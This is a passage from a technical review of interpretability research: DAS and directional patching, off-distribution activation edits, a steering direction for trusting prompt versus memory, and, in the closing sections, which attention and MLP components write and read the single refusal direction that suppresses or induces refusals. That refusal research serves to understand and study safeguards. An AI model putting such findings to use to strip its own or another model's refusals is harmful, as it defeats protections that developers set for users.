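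Both papers agree that the network passes its input through $h_3$, so $(0,0,1)$ is the right direction. The row-space part of this direction is $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$, and Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along it transfers only 20% of the original effect.

The calculation depends on leaving that vector at its length of about 0.45, although the patching formula requires length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 removes the discrepancy, because the patch then transfers the full effect. The reply is wrong to claim in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. The example doesn't show that the test works either. With a single output, every direction that affects the output has the same row-space part up to scale, so the misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ would also pass the test.

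The reply is more convincing when it argues that natural activations usually vary in directions that later layers ignore, so an overlap with the null space is normal and no reason to reject a direction. But the problem in GPT-2 was that the learned direction lost most of its effect without the overlap. The reply also claims that patching always yields activations that real inputs can produce. That is true of patching a whole activation, but patching along one direction can produce a point like $(0,-1)$ in the example above, which no input produces.

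Another objection, from Wu and colleagues, is that changing 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the prompts right and their own studies with DAS routinely reach much higher figures. They also point out that the drop in logit difference can exaggerate tiny changes. In a choice between two names, if the probability of the right one falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference drops by about 50%, although the model behaves the same. This warning is sound, but it doesn't fit these data, because the average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and a drop of 46.7% leaves odds of between 6 and 7 to 1.

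Counting only changed answers would also miss components that matter. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search with DAS, intervening on any single head in layer 8 changed no answers. But when they searched over all the layer's heads, leaving out heads 6 and 10 reduced the success rate the most, and Wang and colleagues had earlier found the same two heads important. If several heads share a signal, changing one may shift the model's preference between answers without reversing it.

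Their criticism of the factual experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce "Rome", and there is no evidence that it would work for other landmarks. These experiments show that misleading directions exist, but they are weak evidence of how often DAS would find one with proper training and test sets. The names task does not have this problem.

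The two groups largely agree on what GPT-2 does. In the replication, a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 changed about 70% of answers, and one inside the MLP changed 4%. A direction just before layer 8 changed about 11%, and one in the output of that layer's attention changed 48%, so attention appears to write most of the signal. Neither group concludes that the MLP carries the order of the names.

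They disagree about how to describe what the patch did. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP could contain two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel out. In the two-coordinate example, these are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, and patching along only one of them stops them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues find this unlikely, because the effect also appears with random weights and because such a pair would have to exist in nearly every MLP between communicating heads. They also concede that rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the misleading direction look like the faithful one. The distinction between the two directions therefore assumes that heads and MLPs are meaningful units. Localisation already makes that assumption, and a patch that works equally well in a random MLP can't be used to decide which component carries the signal.

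### How often edits leave the natural distribution

Even the faithful direction in the toy network produces off-distribution activations, which are unlike any that the model produces on ordinary inputs. Patching $h_3$ from an input $x'$ gives $(x, 0, x')$, which no single input produces unless $x = x'$. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, investigated how common such activations are and when they matter.

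They begin with a geometric argument. Suppose that the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Take the first coordinate from $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$. Both points are on the edge of the disc, but the combination is $(r,r)$, at a distance of

$$\sqrt{r^2+r^2} = r\sqrt2$$

from the centre, about 41% too far out. They prove that for any convex shape other than a box with sides parallel to the axes, some pair of points will produce a combination outside it.

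The proof is about the worst pairs and not typical ones. If activations fill the disc evenly and the pairs are random, only about one combination in ten falls outside. Grant and colleagues therefore also measured real edits, using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. They compared edited activations with natural ones for three methods:

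- adding mean differences that change how Llama-3-8B-Instruct links entities to their attributes;
- replacing activations in the same model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions;
- patching with Boundless DAS, a variant that also learns how many dimensions to patch.

All three gave larger distances than those between natural activations. The autoencoder result measures only reconstruction error because no feature was edited, and changing a feature's strength could increase the distance. Grant and colleagues stress that these distances don't invalidate the methods, since an unusual activation may still have the right effect for the right reason.

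### Harmless and pernicious divergence

They call a divergence harmless if it makes no difference to the claim that the experiment is meant to support, and describe two common cases. One is a change that the rest of the network ignores:

$$f(h+\delta) = f(h),$$

where $f$ stands for all the later layers and $\delta$ for the unnatural part of the edit. The other is an unusual combination of values that stays on the correct side of every decision boundary. Suppose that later layers use only the sign of a quantity $b$, which is normally 1 when another quantity $a$ is low and 3 when $a$ is high. Patching $b = 1$ into a text with high $a$ creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but $b$ is still positive and the output doesn't change.

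A pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, meaning some unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit. Makelov and colleagues' dormant direction is an example. Grant and colleagues show that simple mean differences can cause the same problem. In their small network, a text belongs to class A if any of three hidden units is active. The third unit computes

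$$\max(0,\; h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4).$$

Class A has the activations $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and class B has $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The third unit outputs zero for all four activations. The mean of A minus the mean of B is $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0,\,-0.5)$, and adding it to the first B activation gives $(0.5,\,0.5,\,1,\,-0.5)$. The third unit now outputs 0.5, and the other two output zero. The network's output switches to class A, as intended, but entirely through a unit that no natural text activates.

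They propose checking this by moving the edited activation to the nearest point between the two natural A activations. That point is $(0.5,\,0.5,\,1,\,0)$, where the network no longer classifies the activation as A, and they take this as confirmation that the switch depended on the divergence. But the check is too strict, because it also rejects a legitimate pathway. The mean difference moves the second B activation into class A as well, through the first unit, which natural A texts do use. Moving that edited activation to the nearest point between the A activations gives the same point, so it fails the check too, because this point is the average of class A and the network doesn't classify that average as A.

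An edit can also look harmless in the contexts a researcher tests but change behaviour in others. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value that favours it. The unedited network outputs C only when the context value exceeds 1.25, but after the edit to the first B activation, 0.75 is enough. Tests with context values below 0.75 would not reveal the difference. No one can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far edits move activations from the natural distribution and trying the same edit in varied contexts.

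Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. The edit through the third unit is good evidence that adding the vector changes the class, but not that the network normally distinguishes A from B in that way.

### Training edits to stay close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce the risk by adding a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, to the training of DAS. Suppose that a patch should produce an activation with a high $a$ and a low $b$. They collect natural activations that have those values and average them to get a target, $h_{CL}$. The penalty on the patched activation $\hat h$ is

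$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac12\lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{CL}),$$

and DAS minimises $\mathcal{L}_{DAS} + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{CL}$, where $\varepsilon$ sets the weight of the penalty. In a Llama-based model, small values of $\varepsilon$ brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate.

They also tested a version that applies the penalty only along the learned directions. The data were artificial activations in ten classes, with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. Ordinary DAS gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the meaningful dimensions. Training on the penalty alone reduced it to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions also transferred better to classes not used in training. Over 30 training runs, the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the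 new classes. These runs used three combinations of losses, though, so the losses may have affected distance and accuracy separately.

The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues point out that a smaller divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. The average of several natural activations may also be a poor target, as it would be for class A in their example. The method also needs natural examples with exactly the values that each patch should produce, which is a drawback for anyone who edits activations to avoid writing counterfactual prompts. The dataset for the Llama experiment contained few such examples, so Grant and colleagues had to generate a suitable text for every patch.

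## Trusting the prompt or trusting memory: one direction for a choice

One way to guard against a misleading DAS direction is to find which activations a behaviour depends on before learning a direction in them. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) did this in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* to study what a model does when the prompt contradicts its training. After "The capital of France is London. What is the capital of France?", a model can answer "London" from the prompt or "Paris" from memory, meaning the knowledge stored in its weights. The better source depends on the task. A summary of a newspaper article should follow the article, but a critique of it should also draw on the model's memory.

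### An instruction as the only difference

Minder and colleagues added an instruction to each prompt, either "Only listen to the context" or "Ignore the context". The two versions contain the same false claim and the same question but have different correct answers. Swapping the instruction produces a counterfactual prompt for any fact, which avoids most of the work of writing pairs. The instructions differ in length, but this matters little because they patched only at the last token.

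They scored models by pair accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly under both instructions. A model that always repeats the prompt scores zero. To get a model that did the task well, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples, using paragraphs written by a language model to support false facts. The fine-tuned model reached 95% pair accuracy.

### Narrowing the search to a few layers

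The model has 32 layers, so there are over four billion sets of layers to patch. Minder and colleagues avoided testing every set by using a search that takes a number of runs roughly proportional to the number of layers. They patched the outputs of whole attention layers and measured the probability of each answer in the middle of the model with a Patchscope, which uses the model itself to translate an activation into probabilities for words.

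1. Patch layer 0, then layers 0 and 1, and so on, until the other prompt's answer has a probability of at least 85% at some layer.
2. Drop layers from the start of this range for as long as the probability stays that high.
3. If later layers suppress the answer again, patch those too, until it clearly wins at the output.

They ran the search on three kinds of prompt pair, to separate the choice of source from the two answers it chooses between.

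| What differs between the prompts | Example | Attention layers that carry the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context" | 12–16 |
| Question, with the context ignored | The capital of France or of Italy | 13–18 and 24 |
| Claim, with the context followed | London or Rome as the capital of France | Mainly from 24 on |

Patching layers 12 to 16 switched the answer in both directions. The answer from the prompt remained improbable until after layer 24, which suggests that the patch did not copy in the answer itself. Minder and colleagues therefore think that layers 12 to 16 encode which source to use, and that later layers such as 24 use this to retrieve the answer. The evidence is weaker for answers from memory, because the layers that bring in the remembered answer overlap with those that carry the instruction.

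The search covered only attention. As a check, they patched the outputs of all the MLPs at the last token, using prompts with different remembered answers. The other prompt's answer reached an average probability of at most 54%, compared with 86% from patching seven attention layers. But they had fine-tuned only the attention matrices, which may have pushed the model towards solving the task with attention.

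### A value that replaces the instruction

Minder and colleagues then looked for a direction in the residual stream after layer 16, the last layer in the range that carried the instruction. They used essentially one-dimensional DAS, training a unit vector $u$ so that directional patching along it made the other prompt's answer as probable as possible. They trained only on pairs that the model already answered correctly.

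If $u$ carries the choice of source, setting the projection on $u$ should be enough to control the answer without an instruction. They removed the instruction from the prompt and set the projection to a fixed number $c$. The model should answer "London" with $c = 6$ and "Paris" with $c = -6$. Pair accuracy was 83%, so each setting on its own worked at least 83% of the time. The edit changes one number in one layer and recovers most of the 95% that the model achieves with instructions.

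The same direction worked in versions of the model that had never trained on the task:

- In the ordinary instruct model, without examples in the prompt, setting the value gave a pair accuracy of 73%, well above what the instructions achieved.
- In the base model, which has no training in following instructions, it gave 0% without examples. With ten examples in the prompt, it beat both the instructions and the steered fine-tuned model.
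- In a fine-tuned version of the base model, it worked relatively poorly.

The 73% result is the most informative because it means fine-tuning did not create the direction from nothing. The weak result in the fine-tuned base model is harder to reconcile with Minder and colleagues' view that the direction is fundamental and that different kinds of training teach a model to set it. They suggest that this model's weights had moved furthest from those of the model in which they found $u$.

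They also measured the gap between the average projections under the two instructions in different versions of the model. Versions with a larger gap did the task better, with a correlation of 0.908. The same procedure found usable directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B. Gemma needed settings of −100 for memory and 150 for the prompt. Because these are not symmetric about zero, reflecting the projection about zero would have been a poor way to switch sources in Gemma.

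The direction works best when the model can copy its answer from the prompt. A model given the claim "(5+1)/2 = 7" only has to repeat 7, but a model given "5+1 = 8" has to use the false step to calculate the rest, which models did less reliably. The direction may therefore control copying more than it controls which premises a model reasons from.

### Prompts first, direction second

Locating the layer with prompts guards against the failure that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2, where patching a direction in an MLP had a large effect although patching the whole MLP had none. Minder and colleagues knew before training $u$ that replacing the whole residual stream after layer 16 switched the answer. They also trained $u$ in one layer chosen beforehand, instead of trying 32 layers and keeping the one with the best score.

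A direction in the right layer can still act partly through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The correlation of 0.908 doesn't exclude this, because the misleading direction in the two-coordinate example also separated the two kinds of prompt. The settings of 6 and −6 may be unnatural too, since Minder and colleagues chose them by their results on a validation set rather than from the usual projections under each instruction.

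Working in this order also assumes three things. First, the model must respond to the instruction, because otherwise patching has no difference to trace. This is why the fine-tuning was necessary. Second, the choice must show up at the last token, the only position patched. Third, a direction learned from how the model follows an instruction must also be the one that controls the choice when the prompt contains no instruction. The steering results support this third assumption, at least for short answers to factual questions.

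Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, later ran the method as a baseline on different questions, where it worked less well. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering towards memory raised the share of replies that gave only the remembered answer from 33.7% to 53.5%. Steering towards the prompt raised the share that gave only the prompt's answer from 49.4% to 52.3%. Pair accuracy on these questions can't have exceeded 52.3%, compared with 73% in the original study of the same model. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because Lou and colleagues searched longer replies for both answers and counted a reply that mentioned both for neither source.

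Their own method chooses the layer without patching. It compares the average activation on bare questions with the average on the same questions after a contradicting passage, and picks the layer where the angle between the two averages is largest. The difference between the averages is the steering direction. This method picked layer 10 in Llama and beat the baseline by about three percentage points whichever way they steered. When they steered at each layer separately, layers with larger angles generally worked better, so the angle is a guide to where steering will succeed that takes little compute.

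But a bare question and a question with a conflicting passage differ in more than the conflict. Lou and colleagues therefore computed control directions from passages that supported the remembered answer and from irrelevant passages. The cosine similarities of these directions with the conflict direction were about 0.90 and 0.88. Steering towards memory with the control directions produced between 27% and 82% of the gain from the conflict direction, depending on the dataset. A good part of that gain thus comes from whatever distinguishes a prompt with a passage from one without. Minder and colleagues avoid this problem because both of their prompts include the passage.

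One direction may also be insufficient when the prompt and memory don't directly conflict. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, point out that the two can agree or can each supply half of an answer. If a projection measures reliance on the prompt minus reliance on memory, it is zero both when a model relies heavily and equally on the two and when it relies on neither. They instead learn two perpendicular directions, with projections $p$ for memory and $q$ for the prompt, and report that these capture interactions that one direction misses. However, they then convert the projections into shares, $|p|/(|p|+|q|)$ and $|q|/(|p|+|q|)$, which add up to 1 and so still can't distinguish heavy use of both sources from light use of both.

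*That's Deprecated!* (2025) extends the question to code generation. It found that the success of steering depended strongly on the task and on whether the researchers steered towards the prompt or towards memory. Larger models were harder to steer on one task and easier on another.

### Examples and steering as changes in belief

Minder and colleagues replaced an instruction with an edit to the model's activations and got nearly the same behaviour. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) give a general account of such substitutions in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They ask how many examples in a prompt have the same effect as a steering vector.

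They gave models questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", preceded by up to 128 similar questions with answers that fit a persona, such as a psychopath. The more examples the prompt contains, the more likely the model is to answer in the same way. They describe this as a growing belief in a concept $c$, here the persona, over the alternative $c'$, the model's usual character. "Belief" means no more than a probability. By Bayes' rule,

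$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')} ,$$

where $x$ is the prompt. The first term on the right is the belief before any examples, and the second is the evidence from the examples.

Steering changes the first term. Suppose a linear probe gives the log-odds of the concept as $w\cdot h$ plus a constant, where $h$ is an activation. Adding $m$ times a steering vector $d$ to $h$ then raises the log-odds by $m\,(w\cdot d)$, whatever the prompt. This shift acts like a change in the initial belief.

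Examples change the second term. If each were worth the same, the evidence would grow in proportion to their number $N$. Earlier work found diminishing returns, so Bigelow and colleagues let the value of the $n$-th example fall as $n^{-\alpha}$, which makes the total grow as $N^{1-\alpha}$. Combining the two effects gives

$$\log o(c\mid x) = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} ,$$

where $o$ is the odds of the persona, $b$ the initial log-odds, $a$ the effect of one unit of steering, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set the value of the examples. The persona becomes the more likely of the two when the right-hand side reaches zero, at

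$$N^{*}(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

With $a = \gamma = 1$, $b = -4$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the prompt needs 16 examples without steering. Steering at a strength of 1 reduces this to 9, a strength of 2 to 4, and a strength of 3 to 1. The first unit of steering replaces seven examples, while the third replaces only three. Steering against the persona, at a strength of −1, raises the number to 25.

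### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with difference-in-means vectors at layer 12. For each of five personas, they fitted the four constants to 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 example counts. They held out a few neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted those results from the rest. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities, and of 0.97 with the number of examples at which the persona took over. Results were similar in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, though the second correlation was lower in Qwen, at 0.91.

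These correlations are impressive, but they are a weaker test of the formula than they look. Most of the held-out strengths lie between strengths used to fit the formula. The probabilities also run from near 0 to near 1 and level off at both ends, so any curve that rises in about the right place will correlate well with them. The results for the crossover point are a better test because they depend on where the curve rises.

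The fit supports the claim that the two effects are additive, but it is weaker evidence for the Bayesian interpretation. Converted to a probability, the formula is an ordinary logistic regression on $m$ and $N^{1-\alpha}$, which can be fitted without assuming anything about priors.

Lou and colleagues' data allow a rough independent check of the formula. As they strengthened the evidence in the prompt from level 1 to level 8, the share of answers from memory fell from 33.7% to 17.1% without steering, and from 56.8% to 47.9% with it. Steering therefore raised the log-odds by about 0.95 at level 1 and 1.5 at level 8, whereas a fixed shift would raise them equally at both levels. The mismatch doesn't refute the formula, because these are shares of questions rather than average probabilities, and some replies gave both answers or neither. But it suggests that the formula may not carry over unchanged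 from personas to factual conflicts.

The formula also holds only for moderate steering strengths, up to about 3 for some personas and 1.5 for others. Beyond that range, the probability of each answer approaches 50%, even after many examples. The linear assumption no longer holds there, probably because the activations are too far from anything the model normally produces. Bigelow and colleagues found no clear steering effect in another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. They also fitted averages over 100 random sets of examples, so a good fit doesn't mean that steering and examples trade off in this way on each prompt.

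### Whether an edit can replace a prompt

If the formula is right, an edit can match the average effect of a prompt on the output, provided that the researcher chooses its strength accordingly. Going from $N_1$ to $N_2$ examples has the same effect as adding

$$m = \frac{\gamma}{a}\left(N_2^{\,1-\alpha} - N_1^{\,1-\alpha}\right)$$

units of steering. With the constants above, going from 4 examples to 9 is worth one unit, as is going from 9 to 16. An edit calibrated on short prompts will therefore represent a different number of examples on long ones.

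The logit difference is a better output measure for such comparisons than a probability, as it is in activation patching. With yes-or-no answers, the logit difference equals the log-odds, and each unit of steering adds the same amount to it.

Steering can match a prompt's effect on the output without locating the components that normally produce it. Examples in a prompt change activations from the first layer on, while a vector added at layer 12 leaves all earlier layers unchanged. If a head in layer 5 detects the pattern in the examples, patching between prompts could find it, but steering at layer 12 could not. The fixed values of 6 and −6 likewise bypass the attention layers that normally process the instruction, so they can help find the later components that respond to the choice of source, but not the ones that determine it.

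Even at the layer of the edit, the two interventions may produce different activations. Bigelow and colleagues recomputed steering vectors from prompts that already contained examples, and a single example sharply reduced their similarity to the original vector. The new vectors also steered less well when scaled to the same length. The researchers have no explanation for this, but it is a reason to doubt that examples simply push the activation further along the original steering vector.

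## Refusal: which components write and read the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction mediated refusal in the chat models they tested. Suppressing it made refusals rarer, and adding it made them more common. This leaves open which components write the direction into the residual stream, and which later components read it and produce the text of a refusal.

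### Patching between steered and unsteered runs

Refusal is awkward to study with ordinary activation patching because a refusal runs over many tokens, and the requests that a model refuses differ in topic and wording from those it answers. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) instead runs the model twice on the same text, adds a steering vector in only one of the runs, and uses the activations from one run as counterfactual activations for the other.

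Suppose the prompt asks how to bake bread. The unsteered model begins its answer with "Sure", while a model steered towards refusal begins with "I can't".

1. Generate the steered answer and keep its text fixed.
2. Run the model on the prompt with and without steering, and take the word that each run prefers next. The output measure is the logit difference between the two words, here "I" and "Sure".
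3. Estimate how much of the change in this measure passes through each connection between two components.
4. Add "I" to the text of both runs and repeat at the next position. If both runs now prefer "can't", skip the position, because steering made no difference there.
5. Average the estimates over the remaining positions and over all the answers.

One pass over the finished answer covers all the positions. In Gemma 2 2B, the two runs ranked different words first at about 40,000 of 154,000 positions. Cheng and colleagues also repeat the procedure with the unsteered answer as the fixed text.

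They estimate these effects with a form of attribution patching. For a connection from the output $u$ of one component to the input $v$ of a later one, the estimated effect is

$$\hat I(u,v) = (u_{\text{steered}}-u_{\text{unsteered}})^{\top}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}}{\partial v}\bigg|_{\,h+\frac{i}{T}s},$$

where $h$ is the activation at the steering layer, $s$ the steering vector and $T = 10$. Averaging the gradient over ten points between the unsteered and the steered activation makes the estimate less likely to miss a connection because the gradient happens to be flat at one of them.

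To test a circuit, Cheng and colleagues steer the model, set every connection outside the circuit to its unsteered value, and measure how much of the steering effect on the logit difference remains. Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. The connections outside the circuit recovered almost nothing. The effect is therefore fairly concentrated, though 8% of the connections in Qwen is about 16,000. They appear to have found and tested the circuits on the same answers, which may slightly inflate the result.

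These circuits contain only components that read the direction, because steering leaves everything before the steering layer unchanged.

### Different vectors, similar circuits

Cheng and colleagues compared three steering vectors, which they added at the same layer. One was a difference in means. They trained another to make the desired answers more probable, and a third to make the model prefer the desired answer to its opposite. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, which correspond to angles of 65 to 84 degrees. The circuits were much more alike. Cheng and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of connections as

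$$\frac{|C_1\cap C_2|}{\min(|C_1|,\,|C_2|)},$$

and found that a smaller circuit for one vector shared about 90% or more of its connections with a larger circuit for another. Chance alone would give much less. If the larger circuit contains 13.7% of Gemma's connections, which is the largest size they compared, it would include 13.7% of a random smaller one on average.

The circuits were also interchangeable. A circuit found with one vector recovered most of another vector's effect, while random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10%. This fits Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that vectors can steer a model similarly even if they differ in parts that don't affect later layers.

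However, the three vectors are not fully independent, because some of the answers used to train the two learned vectors came from a model steered with the difference in means. Part of the overlap may also have little to do with how the model represents refusal, since any vector that changes "Sure" to "I can't" has to act through the components that produce those words. Steering towards another behaviour, such as a formal style, would have shown how much of the circuit is specific to refusal, but Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal.

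### Freezing the attention patterns

A steering vector can affect an attention head through its QK circuit, by changing where the head attends, or through its OV circuit, by changing what the head copies. To separate the two, before each new word Cheng and colleagues ran the model without steering, stored all the attention weights, and forced the steered model to use them. They did the same with the values that the heads copy. Two further tests removed the steering vector's direct effect on the values or on the MLPs but kept its indirect effects through other components.

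| Change to the steered model | Average loss of steering effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Attention patterns frozen | 8.8 |
| Values frozen | 64.0 |
| Direct effect on values removed | 47.0 |
| Direct effect on MLPs removed | 45.2 |

Without these changes, steering altered the model's behaviour on roughly 80% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. Freezing the attention patterns therefore weakened steering only slightly, although the loss reached 15 points in one case. Consistent with this result, at most 8% of the strongest connections in the circuits led into queries or keys, while 16–32% led into values.

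The small role of attention patterns is partly a consequence of adding the same vector $s$ at every token position. In the notation for attention heads introduced earlier, and ignoring normalisation, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ becomes

$$\big(W_Q(x_i+s)\big)^{\top}W_K x_j + \big(W_Q(x_i+s)\big)^{\top}W_K s .$$

The second term is the same for every $j$, and adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change a softmax. The vector can therefore shift the pattern only through the query. What the head copies becomes

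$$\sum_j A_{ij}W_OW_V(x_j+s) = \sum_j A_{ij}W_OW_Vx_j + W_OW_Vs ,$$

because the attention weights add up to 1. The last term, which Cheng and colleagues call the steering value vector, reaches the output whatever the pattern is. Freezing the pattern can't block it.

On an ordinary prompt, the direction may be strong at one word and weak at another, in which case a head has to attend to the right word to pick it up. The freezing experiment is therefore good evidence that steering acts mainly through the OV circuit, but much weaker evidence that attention patterns are unimportant when a model refuses without steering.

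Cheng and colleagues also examined what individual heads do with the vector. They used the logit lens, multiplying each steering value vector by the model's final output matrix to see which words it makes more likely. For one head in Gemma, most of the top 20 words concerned prohibition or prevention, although the top results for the steering vector itself were unrelated fragments. The results for other heads are less convincing. For one, Cheng and colleagues highlight "never", "ephemeral" and "malignant" from a list that is mostly noise.

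Freezing the values also blocks everything that earlier components pass on through attention, whereas the MLP test removes only the direct effect, so the table doesn't show that values matter more than MLPs. The two direct effects are almost the same size, at 47 and 45 points. About half of the strongest connections lead into MLPs, even though MLP inputs account for only 2–7% of all connections. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine the MLPs closely.

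### Attention and MLPs: two results from 2026

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, studied the components that write the direction. For each component $c$ they computed its average output on harmful requests minus its average output on harmless ones, $\Delta\mu_c$, and projected it onto the refusal direction $r$:

$$\alpha_c = \frac{\Delta\mu_c\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}.$$

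Here $r$ is the same difference in means for the residual stream at one layer. Each $\alpha_c$ is the share of $r$ that component $c$ contributes directly, so the values for everything written before that layer add up to 1.

In all four models that Siu and colleagues tested, attention layers made the largest single contributions. Each MLP contributed less, and the MLP contributions were more spread out. The researchers then looked for a smaller set of components that could reproduce most of the effect of editing the whole stream along $r$. In each model, this set contained more MLPs than attention layers, such as nine MLPs and two attention layers in Phi-4-Mini. Even so, the set accounted for only 50–63% of the direction, so many small contributions make up the rest.

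Two MLPs in Qwen3-4B wrote against the refusal direction, but the edit was noticeably less effective when it left them out. As in the earlier example of components A, B and C, the size and sign of a component's direct contribution poorly predict the effect of intervening on it.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, came to a conclusion that looks different. They apply the logit lens to the residual stream and compare words typical of refusing, $R$, with words typical of complying, $C$:

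$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \log\sum_{w\in R}e^{z_w(h)} - \log\sum_{w\in C}e^{z_w(h)},$$

where $z_w(h)$ is the logit of word $w$. The change in this score when a component adds its output measures how much that component favours refusal. In all 18 chat models, MLPs raised the score more for harmful than for harmless requests, and by a larger margin than attention layers did. In the typical chat model, 64% of the positive MLP contribution came from the last quarter of the layers, compared with 23% in versions without chat training.

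They tested this causally with pairs of harmful and harmless requests, copying the output of one layer's attention or MLP from one request to the other just before the answer began. Copying either kind of output moved the final score in the expected direction, and the MLP effect was clearest in later layers. Their title is therefore misleading if it is taken to mean that attention only detects harm and has no effect on refusal.

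In a second experiment, Weng and colleagues tested whether attention acts through later MLPs. They copied the attention outputs in a block of layers, then restored either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs in a few later layers to their original values. The table gives the share of this patch's effect that each restoration removed, measured on requests they hadn't used to choose the layers.

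| Model | Restoring later MLPs | Restoring later attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma4-12B | 82.8% | 19.2% |

A negative figure means the restoration strengthened the effect. In a related experiment, Gemma4-12B refused 14 of 100 harmless requests before the attention patch and 58 after it. With the later MLPs restored, it refused 16.

This is strong evidence that later MLPs pass on much of what attention contributes, at least in two of the three models, but weaker evidence about which MLPs do so. In another comparison, restoring the selected MLPs removed 64–87% of the effect, while restoring a random set of later MLPs removed 30–84%, and Weng and colleagues drew only one random set per model. The account also fits some models poorly. Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning refused 29 of 100 harmless requests after the attention patch, and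 restoring the selected MLPs removed less than a fifth of the change in score.

### Whether the two results conflict

Siu and colleagues measure different things from Weng and colleagues, mostly at different depths. Siu and colleagues count only components before the layer where they measure the direction. In all four of their models, that layer comes before the last quarter of the network, where Weng and colleagues find most of the MLP contribution. An MLP in that last quarter can't contribute to a direction measured earlier, even if it raises the probability of "I can't".

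A component can also score high on one measure and low on the other. In Llama 3.2 3B, Cheng and colleagues found that the difference-in-means vector changed refusals even though the logit lens mapped it to words with no visible connection to refusing. An attention layer that wrote exactly this vector would contribute a lot by Siu and colleagues' measure, but it might barely change Weng and colleagues' score until later components had turned the vector into words.

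The direction is estimated by comparing harmful with harmless requests, so it may partly track whether a request is harmful rather than whether the model will refuse. Weng and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests from the outputs of attention layers and MLPs. The probes on attention outputs did better on average in all 36 models, including those without chat training. Given that result, we would expect attention to contribute heavily to a direction estimated from harmful and harmless requests.

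The three studies are therefore compatible with a sequence in which attention writes much of the direction, later attention values and MLPs read it, and late MLPs make refusal words more likely. No one has traced the whole sequence in one model with one set of requests. Weng and colleagues copied entire attention outputs, which carry the topic of the request along with any signal for refusal. Directional patching of the same outputs would show how much of the effect depends on the refusal direction. If most of the effect remained, the case for this sequence would be much stronger.

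### Where to estimate the direction

Cheng et al. and Siu et al. estimated their difference-in-means directions from the residual stream. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, argue that it is better to estimate a direction from a component's output before that output is added to the stream. They compared the two methods by trying to make models refuse harmful requests more often.

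Adding a direction estimated from Mistral-7B's attention output back to that output left 15% of the requests unrefused, and adding it to the residual stream left 23%. With a direction estimated from the residual stream, the figure was 48%. The paper concludes that it matters where the direction is estimated but not where it is added. The results support the first claim better than the second, because with only 100 requests, the gap between 15% and 23% could be due to chance or could be a real difference.

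The gap probably arises because the mean difference in the stream also includes what earlier components wrote. Suppose activations have two entries, one for refusal and one for topic. The attention output differs by $(1,0)$ between harmful and harmless requests, and everything written earlier differs by $(1,3)$, because harmful requests tend to be about different topics. The stream then differs by $(2,3)$. A step of length 4 along the attention direction changes refusal by 4, while the same step along the stream direction changes refusal by only about 2.2 and topic by about 3.3, which may be enough to spoil the text.

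If this explanation is right, a direction from any component that writes a clean signal should work, not just attention. Bosco and Srinivasan did find that a direction from an MLP output worked equally well. They also tested Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention and passes information along the text through a recurrent state. A direction from the output of its main block worked, while one from the stream did not.

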